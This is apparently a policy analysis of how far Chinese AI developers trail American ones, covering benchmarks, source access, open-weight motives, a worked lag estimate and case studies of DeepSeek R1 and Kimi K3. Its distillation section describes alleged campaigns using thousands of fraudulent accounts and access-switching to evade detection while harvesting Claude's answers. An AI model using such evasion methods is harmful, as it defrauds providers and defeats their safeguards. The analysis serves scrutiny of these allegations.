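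The papers may instead have been an early sign of the much stronger Chinese models of 2025 and 2026, which students who published in 2022 could have helped build. Two measurements of the authorship share are too few to confirm this, and even if it is right, nobody knows how many years to allow between a paper and a model. For now, authorship is reasonable evidence of a country's pool of talent but poor evidence of how far it currently lags.

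Paper counts are probably misleading at the frontier because they favor developers that publish more. Leading American companies keep many of their methods secret, while DeepSeek publishes detailed technical reports.

New companies are also easy to miss. CSET's *Exploring the Company Stage of Development Feature in PARAT* describes a tool that found AI companies through their papers, patents and research spending. Of the 1,013 companies whose stage of development was known, 698 were mature and only 55 were start-ups. CSET acknowledges that this method over-represents mature firms. Moonshot and DeepSeek, both founded in 2023, would have had few papers or patents in their first months.

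Zilan Qian makes the other common criticism, that Americans mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements. CSET mostly avoids this mistake, because Probasco and colleagues say they can't establish whether the PLA has adopted what it asked for. Their broader conclusion, that China is taking "meaningful steps" towards developing and adopting military AI, is reasonable if the steps are requests and contracts. But a reader who remembers only the list of systems could easily think that the PLA has them.

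Articles that Chinese experts write for one another are a useful check. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* examines 59 journal articles from 2020 to 2022 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics. Many of these experts feared that China remained behind the United States in developing and fielding military AI. Officers may exaggerate such problems to win money for their projects, and the articles predate today's language models. But they are less likely to be propaganda than a confident national plan is.

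Procurement requests can also point to weaknesses. A navy that could already find American submarines reliably would have less need for so many new detection tools. This inference is only moderately strong, since militaries also replace equipment that works.

### Losing access to Chinese sources

Analysts now have less of this material to read. On 1 April 2023, the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), which holds an estimated 90% or more of China's scholarly publications, closed several databases to foreign users. These included dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks, according to *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (Times Higher Education, 2023). The same month, the company database Qichacha started asking for a Chinese phone number, which made it hard to verify American government reports that had relied on it, according to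 *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (The China Project, 2023). The market news site investingLive, summarising a Wall Street Journal article, also lists patents and procurement documents as restricted.

CSET's *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid* relays the Journal's finding that American think-tank reports, including CSET's, had alarmed Beijing and helped prompt the restrictions. According to the Indian news site ThePrint, a salesperson at Wind, a financial data provider, instead cited China's law on sending data abroad. Both explanations could be true. If the first is, analysts who cite a source precisely so that others can check their work may also help officials decide which sources to restrict.

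In February 2025, ten Chinese departments issued 30 articles tightening the rules on military information, which took effect on 1 March (Jiang 2025, *China unveils rules on dissemination of military information*). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued Administrative Measures for the Dissemination of Military Information* says the articles prohibit spreading classified or sensitive military information and require platforms to publish only material from approved sources. An analyst quoted by the American broadcaster KION says the authorities had long tolerated much of what military enthusiasts posted. Jamestown Foundation's *Military Content Restrictions Could Indicate Trouble Ahead* suggests several motives besides secrecy, including stopping fake official websites and posts that damaged support for the military.

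Asia Society's *PLA Watch #1* (2025) expects the rules to curb pictures, maps and reports of troop movements, which would be the clearest loss. The rules' effect on procurement notices is harder to predict. The PLA publishes requests partly to reach companies it has never worked with, and it would lose some of those bidders if it stopped. But it could show the notices only to registered Chinese firms.

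Losing access to a source can also create false trends. *New Interactive Resource* (Price, 2021) lists CNKI as one of the sources for CSET's Map of Science in 2021. If CSET later received fewer records from CNKI, Chinese research would appear to shrink even if Chinese scientists wrote as much as before. Analysts should check what a dataset still contains before they interpret a fall in Chinese papers, patents or tenders. They should be especially careful with sensitive subjects, where officials have the most reason to remove documents.

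Saved copies are the best replacement for older material that has gone offline. Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline* describes how researchers who study China have long downloaded documents as soon as they find them. CSET could study the PLA's requests after they went offline only because it had kept the text. For new developments, analysts can use the register of generative AI tools that China's internet regulator still publishes. The register covers start-ups, large companies, state laboratories and government agencies, according to Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, so it could alert an analyst to a developer that no commercial database had labelled as an AI company. But it doesn't show how good the listed tools are.

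## Judging why a rival published and how much it copied

Companies and officials choose what to make public, so an analyst has to consider what they gain by publishing it. A developer's motives matter for judging claims that nobody can test and for guessing whether it will publish its next model too, but they don't affect the result of a fair test on its model.

### What a developer gains by publishing or withholding

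Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. It still planned to give the weights away about a week later. In Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of Brookings explains that giving away the weights can make sense because other companies can then run the model on their own chips and spread it further than Moonshot could, while Moonshot continues to sell access to its own service.

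*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) lists other motives. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, expects free models to create demand for computing, which Alibaba's cloud business sells. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that contributing to open source earns his company respect, which presumably helps it recruit and impress investors. Free weights also limit what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge for a slightly better model. Publishing can also please officials. Premier Li Qiang publicly backed open-source models in March 2025, according to Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory*.

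A developer that withholds a model can charge more for it and keep competitors from studying it. In March 2024 Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said that open-sourcing a leading model would very likely be irrational, but that laggards might do it. In 2025 he gave several reasons for releasing K2, including finding more customers. If he still holds his 2024 view, Moonshot will stop publishing weights when it nears the lead, and comparisons of open-weight models with closed ones will then overstate China's lag.

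Chan thinks a shortage of chips makes publishing weights more attractive to Chinese companies but doesn't fully explain why they do it. Kotasthane and colleagues reject the idea that these companies publish mainly because they lack chips to serve users, and point out that Alibaba has the most computing power in China and also publishes the most. Chan's view better fits the cases of Alibaba, which sold Qwen3-Max without releasing its weights, and of Moonshot and DeepSeek, which both struggled to serve their best models in 2026.

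### Cheap claims and checkable ones

A claim is cheap if a company could make it just as easily when it was false. To judge one, an analyst can ask what the company would have said if the facts had been different:

odds after the claim = odds before × P(claim if true) / P(claim if false)

Three days after K3's launch, Alibaba introduced a preview of Qwen3.8-Max and claimed that it trailed only Anthropic's Fable 5, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Suppose a company would make such a claim 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. That ratio of 1.5 should raise a reader's confidence in the claim from 50% to only 60%. If the weights were already public, outsiders could expose a false claim within days, so the company might make one only 10% of the time. The ratio would then be 9, and the reader's confidence should rise from 50% to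 90%. These percentages are invented, but they show how much the risk of exposure matters. Alibaba had promised to release the weights, which made its claim somewhat more credible than a press release alone.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, an analyst can ignore the developer's claims and test the model. Unlike a press release, a fair test proves that the developer has at least the ability the model shows, whatever its reasons for publishing. Neither a test nor a press release sets an upper limit on the developer's ability.

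### DeepSeek's admission

The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that DeepSeek's own technical report places V4 about three to six months behind the best models. DeepSeek would almost certainly have said if V4 had matched them, so the admission is good evidence that it had not.

DeepSeek's estimate that V4 was "three to six" months behind is much weaker evidence against a longer lag. If V4 was eight months behind, as CAISI estimated, DeepSeek might still have written the same thing. Anyone could download V4 and check, so DeepSeek couldn't plausibly claim to be level, but a modest understatement of the lag would be harder to disprove.

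A company worried about American sanctions might also want to look weaker than it is. DeepSeek did claim less than it could have, since CAISI found a lag of only two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. But CAISI and UK AISI found lags of five months or more on their own tests, so there's little sign that DeepSeek was hiding V4's strength.

DeepSeek also said V4 equals GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 in reasoning and agent tasks. This comparison is more useful than the range in months because testers can run the same models, as UK AISI did when it matched V4 with Opus 4.5 on short cyber tasks.

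An omission can be informative when the publisher had a reason to include the missing detail. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations points out that DeepSeek named the chips it used to train V3 but not those it used for V4. If DeepSeek had trained V4 on Huawei's chips, it would have had a national success to announce, as Meituan did with LongCat. Its silence is some evidence that it used foreign chips, but doesn't show whether it smuggled them, as American officials allege, or rented them abroad.

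### Xi's speech and the missing weights

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" and announced a 29-country body for AI cooperation. The speech is almost no evidence about the gap between China and its rivals, because Xi had reasons to give it whether China was ahead or behind. If Chinese models were the best, he would want other countries to adopt them, and if they weren't, Chinese developers would benefit from other people's open work.

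It is slightly better evidence about policy, because Beijing would embarrass itself by forbidding open releases soon afterwards. But Beijing could still keep a few of the strongest models closed while companies published the rest. Kotasthane and colleagues expect restrictions to begin around late 2028 and give three conditions that could lead to them: a few companies dominating the Chinese market, foreign users becoming dependent on Chinese technology, and free models having already made AI cheap. Analysts can watch for these conditions, though the date is a guess.

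So far there are few signs of a retreat from open weights. Moonshot sold access to K3 and K3.1 Pro before publishing their weights, and Alibaba introduced Qwen3.8-Max as a preview with only a promise of weights. A company could delay release to earn some money first whether it meant to keep publishing weights or was preparing to stop, so the delays are weak evidence of a retreat. A broken promise would be better evidence, but Moonshot did eventually release K3's weights.

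A developer may withhold a model's weights because the model is too valuable to give away, or because it is too weak to do well in outside tests. An analyst who can buy access should test the model before deciding which is more likely.

### What the distillation allegations establish

An analyst can't tell from a model's capabilities alone whether its developer could have built it independently. A Chinese developer that trains on Claude's answers, a form of distillation, may produce a model as useful to the Chinese military as one built independently. But if American companies then cut off its access to their models, its next model might improve much less. Evidence of distillation is therefore much more useful for predicting how fast a rival might advance alone than for judging what it can field today.

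Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It says they collected answers for training, generated practice tasks and used Claude to grade other answers.

| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets | How Anthropic identified the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
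| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, answers that avoid censored topics | Request data traced to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer use, vision | Request data that matched senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

DeepSeek accounts for less than 1% of the 16 million exchanges. Michael Horowitz, also writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, mistakenly attributes all of them to DeepSeek.

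Anthropic is in a good position to know who used its service, and it says other companies confirmed some of its findings. OpenAI and Google made their own disclosures about distillation, which Toner (2026) cites in Senate testimony. But Anthropic's post contains no logs, so outsiders have to trust its attribution.

The post also doesn't measure how much the exchanges helped, and their number shows only how hard a company tried. If each exchange with DeepSeek contained 10,000 tokens, a generous assumption, the total would be 1.5 billion tokens, or about 0.01% of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. That comparison may understate the importance of distillation, because a small amount of good reasoning data can matter a lot late in training.

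The accusation against K3 was less detailed. In July 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that the government had "information" that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. He also alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection, according to Business Today's *US claims China's Moonshot AI used Anthropic's Fable 5*. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers objected to the lack of evidence.

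In September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, unrelated to CAISI) made a broader charge in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government probably knew. They repeated the charge that Moonshot used Fable to train K3. They also said Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026, as Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports.

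Three agencies' support makes it more likely that distillation took place, but parts of their account are careless. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, so neither could have been used to train the original R1, which came out in January 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later updates, but in that case the agencies' dates are wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download.

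The agencies also infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development. But scale and sophistication don't show how much distillation contributed, just as Anthropic's count of exchanges doesn't measure their effect. The agencies complain about DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost without estimating what the distilled data was worth. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens would cost $150,000, which would hardly change the total. However, DeepSeek's saving is what it would have spent to produce equally good data itself, which could be far more. McGuire puts the savings from distillation at hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars but shows no calculation.

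The denials on record come from the Chinese government. Its embassy in Washington called the charge against Moonshot "entirely unfounded". A Chinese Ministry of Commerce spokesperson says in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the accusations lack evidence and that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered Anthropic's allegations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and Moonshot didn't reply to CyberScoop about K3. An innocent company would have reason to deny such a charge but might stay silent on legal advice, so the silence is only weak evidence of guilt.

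The ministry also points to how soon Chinese models follow American ones, presumably because this leaves little time to copy. That is a fair argument about pretraining, which a developer would have started before the American model came out, but it is less persuasive about later training. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

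### Evidence that could separate copying from independent progress

Access logs are the best evidence that a company collected a model's answers. American developers could let an independent examiner inspect the logs without publishing customers' data. The examiner could check whether the requests came before the Chinese model's release and covered the skills in which that model improved.

Other researchers have looked for traces of copying in the models themselves. Users have reported K3 introducing itself as Claude, but the public web contains plenty of Claude's output, so a model could pick up the name by accident. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that telling K3 it was Claude didn't change its style or behaviour. If Moonshot did train K3 on Claude's answers, those answers seem to have blended into its ordinary character. K3's safety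 behaviour resembled Claude's, but so did that of other Western models, so the resemblance is poor evidence of copying.

Similarity between two models can also mislead about who copied whom. Kotasthane and colleagues cite a finding that Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 behave more alike as agents than some pairs of Claude models do. But Moonshot first released K2 in July 2025, two months before Sonnet 4.5, so the original K2 can't have learned from Sonnet 4.5. The resemblance could come from an older Claude model, or the finding may concern a later version of K2.

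The Decoder suggests that K3's uneven skills support the charge that it was trained on Claude's answers. K3 did well on general benchmarks but poorly at writing exploits, and Anthropic's filters block many hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's public answers would see few examples of hacking. But a model whose developer had neglected hacking would show the same pattern. A better test would compare cyber tasks that the filters allow with equally difficult ones that they block. Neglect would be a less convincing explanation if K3 did well only on the allowed tasks and models with no suspected link to Claude didn't show that difference.

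There is also evidence of independent work. V4 has a new design for handling very long texts with less compute. DeepSeek couldn't have copied it from Claude's answers, which don't reveal Claude's internal design. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks K3 is too good for distillation to explain, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*. His opinion is somewhat more credible because OpenAI has itself accused Chinese companies of distillation.

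*On Kimi K3*, a thezvi blog post, concludes that distillation from Claude clearly contributed to K3's performance but accounts for nowhere near all of it. A preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's index puts K3 on the existing trend for Chinese models, which makes a sudden gain from copying Fable less likely. But if earlier Chinese models also relied on distillation, the trend already includes its effect.

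American companies could produce much stronger evidence of copying. The agencies recommend that companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. A company could plant a harmless pattern in those answers that appears nowhere else, and give an outside party a sealed description of it. If the pattern later turned up in a Chinese model's downloadable weights, chance and ordinary web text would be unlikely to explain it.

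Researchers could roughly estimate how much copying helps by training two copies of one open base model, one with a stronger model's answers and one without, and comparing the results. The estimate wouldn't necessarily apply to Moonshot, which might have produced good training data of its own if it had been unable to use Claude's.

### Who gains from a large or small gap

American sources have interests of their own. Anthropic supports export controls and competes with the companies it accuses. It argues that Chinese progress based on distillation doesn't show that the controls have failed, and that distillation at scale requires advanced chips. McGuire thinks the seven-month American lead shows that the controls are working, and wants to tighten them to extend the lead to years.

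Together, these arguments favour tighter controls whatever the gap is, because they treat a wide gap as a sign that controls work and a narrow one as a sign that China is copying and smuggling. Opponents can do the same by treating a narrow gap as proof that controls have failed and a wide one as proof that they are unnecessary. The gap can support either side's case only if that side says in advance what result would count against it. Chip makers that want to sell to China have a simpler interest in a narrow gap, which makes the controls look futile.

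Views on regulation can also give people a reason to present the gap between American and Chinese AI as narrow or wide. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) describes how David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, used K3's scores to argue that America was "tying itself in knots" with rules. A narrow gap helps his case. Someone who wants domestic rules would usually prefer a wide gap, because it leaves time to be careful, but an advocate of a treaty with China might stress that the two countries are close.

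Officials may be building a case for action. Kratsios accused Moonshot a day after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the government was investigating Chinese distillation and might impose sanctions. The administration was also defending open-weight models in general, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Accusing Moonshot of theft let the administration threaten the company without opposing open weights, which many American start-ups use. The accusation may still be true, but these possible motives are a reason to ask for the evidence.

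American developers also learn from one another's models. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, OpenAI noted that Elon Musk admitted in court to using output from OpenAI's models to train xAI's models. An analyst who adjusts for the benefit of copying when assessing Chinese models, but not American ones, will overstate the lead American developers would have if everyone worked alone.

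## Writing the estimate and checking it against past surprises

A minister who asks how far China is behind needs one answer, but the public record consists of scores and dates, all somewhat uncertain. An analyst can combine them by starting with the lag between the two sides' public models, correcting it for benchmarks that overstate what a model can do, and then allowing for how long each side waits before releasing its models.

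### A worked estimate

For example, when Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. The best estimate puts K3 just above GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had released 5.3 months earlier, so the public lag is 5.3 months. American scores rise by about 15 points a year, so the lag would be about 6.6 months if K3's true score were at the bottom of the interval and about 3.2 months if it were at the top.

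Most of the benchmarks behind that score are public, and Moonshot supplied some of the results itself. The comparison of 17 benchmarks discussed earlier found open models about four months further behind on private tests than on public ones, but secrecy probably explains only part of that gap. A correction of 0 to 3 months seems reasonable, with a midpoint of 1.5.

Outsiders don't know how long OpenAI held GPT-5.3-Codex or Moonshot held K3 before release. If OpenAI held its model for one to three months and Moonshot for up to two, the midpoints differ by one month, which adds a month to the lag. scaling01 also thinks the more thorough safety testing at American laboratories could add about a month.

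internal lag = 5.3 + 1.5 + 2 − 1 = 7.8 months

| Input | Midpoint or best estimate | Range | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public lag | 5.3 months | 3.2 to 6.6 | 40% |
| Benchmark correction | 1.5 months | 0 to 3 | 31% |
| American release delay | 2 months | 1 to 3 | 14% |
| Chinese release delay | 1 month | 0 to 2 | 14% |

If the four errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the analyst can combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The range then extends √(2.1² + 1.5² + 1² + 1²) = 2.9 months below the estimate and √(1.3² + 1.5² + 1² + 1²) = 2.4 months above it. The internal lag is about 8 months, with a range of roughly 5 to 10. If every error went the same way, which is unlikely, the lag could be as short as 2 months or as long as 13.

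The shares in the last column compare the squared widths of the ranges. The largest share comes from K3's score, which more testing can make more precise. But even if testers knew the score exactly, the range for the internal lag would only narrow from 5.3 months to 4.1, because the other inputs depend on things nobody has published. Those inputs are also matters of judgement, and an analyst who thought the benchmark correction could be as high as four months would find that it contributed more uncertainty than the score.

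If Epoch AI replaces Moonshot's figures with its own and K3's score falls, the analyst should also reduce the correction to avoid adjusting for the same inflation twice.

### Stating likelihood and confidence

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) has rules for how American intelligence analysts state a judgement like this. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, gives each expression of likelihood a numerical meaning:

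| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind an estimate are. Someone who has watched a coin land a thousand times and someone who has never seen it may both put the chance of heads at 50%, but the first has far better grounds for it. ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers easily confuse them.

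The National Intelligence University (NIU) notes that the flawed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004, Congress required evaluations of analysts' methods, and the first version of the directive followed in 2007.

Applied to K3, the rules might produce something like this:

> When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, American developers were very likely at least five months ahead of Chinese developers in general capability, counting unreleased models. The central estimate is eight months. Confidence is low because K3's score comes from a small number of tests and both release delays are assumptions. The estimate assumes that no Chinese developer had a model equal to K3 more than two months before its release. If one had such a model nearly nine months before, the two sides were level. A Chinese release far above the existing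 trend would suggest a smaller American lead. Evidence that OpenAI had used GPT-5.3-Codex internally for more than three months would suggest a larger one.

The arithmetic gives about a 95% chance that the lag was at least five months. "Very likely" is a better description than "almost certain" because the assumed ranges could be wrong. The same evidence gives only a roughly even chance that the lag was eight months or more, so a headline of "eight months behind" would hide much of the uncertainty.

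ODNI also asks analysts to assess plausible alternatives, especially when an unlikely one would have serious consequences. One alternative is that Chinese developers privately have very good models, which Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, calls "quite possible" in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). He offers no evidence, but the estimate should still state the possibility and show how much it would matter. Each extra month that a Chinese developer held a K3-level model shortens the internal lag by a month.

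Analysts must also explain why a judgement has changed. An analyst comparing CAISI's May 2026 estimate of an eight-month lag with its July estimate of six months, for example, would have to mention that the benchmarks had changed in between.

### DeepSeek R1, January 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day, and President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry.

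Much of what surprised people was already public. DeepSeek had let users try an early version of R1, R1-Lite-Preview, in November 2024. In late December it published the V3 technical report, which gave the number of chips, the training hours and the $5.6 million cost. The report also disclosed that DeepSeek had used a model from the R1 series to teach V3 to reason, so a careful reader could tell almost four weeks before R1's release that a stronger reasoning model existed.

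ChinaTalk published a translated interview with DeepSeek's founder in November, and Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, remarked on V3's tiny budget the day the model came out. Investors either missed this evidence or didn't act on it until R1 and DeepSeek's free app became popular.

The conclusion that a Chinese developer could stay within months of the frontier still holds. In May 2025, the security company Recorded Future (2025) used public ratings to judge that Chinese models were "likely" three to six months behind. Later estimates for general capability are mostly between four and eight months, so this one has held up fairly well.

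Other conclusions did not hold up. The $5.6 million covered only V3's official training run, not the cost of building a leading AI company. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported in July 2026 that AI spending still accounted for an outsized share of American growth, although investors had feared that cheap models would reduce spending on AI hardware.

DeepSeek's price advantage was also temporary. *Red Lines* (Remler 2026), a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) report, cites CAISI's finding that one American model cost 35% less to use than a DeepSeek model of similar ability. CAISI published the finding in September 2025, so it doesn't show that R1 was expensive that January.

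That was the first time the American government had comprehensively compared DeepSeek's models with leading American ones, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). It came more than eight months after R1, when people had already formed firm opinions. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* argues that many Americans still live in the "DeepSeek shock" even though evaluations keep finding China behind.

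### Kimi K3 and Amodei's forecast

On 5 May 2026, Dario Amodei said that Chinese models were "maybe six to 12 months behind". Lichtenberg's *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question* (2026) reports that Amodei was discussing the tens of thousands of software flaws that Mythos had found, and how long companies had to fix them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities* describes the forecast more precisely as the time until Chinese models match Mythos's capabilities.

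Moonshot released K3 ten weeks later. Axios set the release beside Amodei's estimate and concluded that it showed how quickly an American lead could shrink. Some analysts thought K3 could bring the gap to within "weeks", according to Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. The evidence that followed measured several different things:

| Date in 2026 | Evidence | What it measured |
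|---|---|---|
| 16 July | K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks | Coding, agents, vision and knowledge, with no cyber tests |
| July | Third on Artificial Analysis' index | Mostly agent tasks and short coding problems |
| 23 July | 32% on ExploitBench, against 76% for leading American models | Writing exploits |
| Mid-September | Ninth on Artificial Analysis' index | The same model's rank after newer releases |

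Only the 23 July results from UK AISI / CAISI bear directly on Amodei's claim, and they support it. People had wrongly read general scores as evidence about cyber capability, but the estimate itself had not failed.

This doesn't prove Amodei right, since a test in July could only have shown that a lag of at least six months was too long. He also left the starting date unclear. If the lag runs from his remarks, Chinese models would match Mythos between November 2026 and May 2027. The window would open in October if the lag runs from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April, and in late August if it runs from the day staff got an early version. K3 came out before all three dates. The forecast would have been easier to check if Amodei had named a test, a score and a starting date.

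A forecast of general ability gives similar dates. scaling01 extended the Chinese trend on the ECI and found that it would reach Mythos Preview's estimated score in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. Moonshot's own trend would reach it in December 2026. These forecasts estimate when China will match today's best American capability, while the worked estimate above dates when America reached K3's level. The two methods give different lags whenever the leader has just made an unusually large advance.

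Analysts can also make the mistake in the other direction. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* uses a general seven-month lag for Chinese models to argue how long Mythos' cyber capabilities will remain exclusive. But Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch's cyber index. If Chinese models kept following that trend seven months behind, they would need about 14 months to match Mythos. A Chinese developer might make a similar jump and match it much sooner, but analysts can't tell from the general lag whether that will happen.

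### Mistakes that recur

In both episodes, the lag looks much shorter if an analyst treats a release date as the date of a capability. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. It came out six weeks after the full version of o1 but more than four months after a weaker preview. Neither date shows when OpenAI first had the capability internally.

A developer can also improve a model without releasing a new one. UK AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview solved a simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", that no model had solved before. An analyst who dated every Mythos result to the original announcement would have dated that skill too early.

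K3 fell from third to ninth without becoming worse, which shows the danger of judging from one snapshot. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) attributes the fall to newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. The index ranks models rather than countries, so several releases from one company can push a rival down several places. The lag in months is steadier, but it also grows between releases. scaling01 put K3 about 1.5 months behind on this index at its release, so two months later the same model would have been about 3.5 months behind.

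Much of the surprise in both cases came from ignoring public evidence. DeepSeek's December report contained the cost that alarmed investors in January. In CAISI's May results, V4 matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics but was far behind in hacking, which gave little reason to expect K3's general scores to carry over to hacking.

An early estimate can be uncertain as long as the analyst says so. Soon after K3's release, thezvi judged that it was at least four months behind and probably about six, and warned that his error bars were larger than usual. His estimate was more useful than the first excitement or the reaction a week later, when Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* summed up the early technical verdict as "meh".

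### Faster assessments

Remler wants the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment of each major Chinese model within 72 hours of its release, with any classified findings ready within 96. Commerce would announce in advance whose models it would assess and use a standard set of tests. He proposes $10–20 million a year for CAISI to do this work.

Part of the delay Remler wants to remove comes after testing ends. By June 2026 Commerce had published only three assessments, and he writes that each came out weeks or months after the evaluators had finished. More money wouldn't fix that, but an order from the Commerce Secretary to publish on time might. The pace has since improved. CNAS (2026) counted five reports by mid-August, and the joint assessment of K3 took only a week.

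That assessment also shows the drawbacks of speed. UK AISI / CAISI had to use Moonshot's hosted service and estimated K3's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark. They updated the page on 12 August. A 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 19 July, the day Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers and more than a week before it was due to publish the weights. The deadline therefore needs a clear starting point, which should be the release of the weights for security tests that require a private copy.

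Very early capability estimates can change a lot. scaling01 first converted K3's result on Artificial Analysis' index into an ECI score of 158.3. Before the article was finished, preliminary results from Epoch AI lowered the estimate to 155.5. At the American pace of progress, that difference equals more than two months of lag.

A 72-hour report on R1 would have appeared four days before the market fell. But tests of the model alone might not have calmed investors, who were worried about cost. An analyst could have addressed that worry before R1 came out by writing a page explaining what DeepSeek's December report did and didn't include.

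Publishing in stages would be a sensible compromise. Within three days, CAISI could summarise the developer's documents and report the results of quick security tests, such as how easily attackers can hijack the model. Capability results could follow within two weeks, and an estimate of the lag could follow once CAISI had run its full suite. Each version should explain what has changed, as ODNI requires of intelligence analysts. Readers may remember only the first version, so it should not give a lag in months.

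Remler would give the lag less attention. He argues that a wide lead encourages complacency and a narrow one encourages defeatism, while the danger from a Chinese hacking model depends on what it can do. K3's single complete run through the simulated network attack supports his argument. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had initial access. Those companies are no safer if American models are better at such attacks. But a government still needs an estimate of the lag to judge how long it has to prepare for the next capability.

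Evidence about chips, hiring and military purchases changes too slowly for a three-day report. It would better suit the twice-yearly report on China's AI industry that Remler also proposes, which would give Congress a regular baseline for judging whether its policies work.
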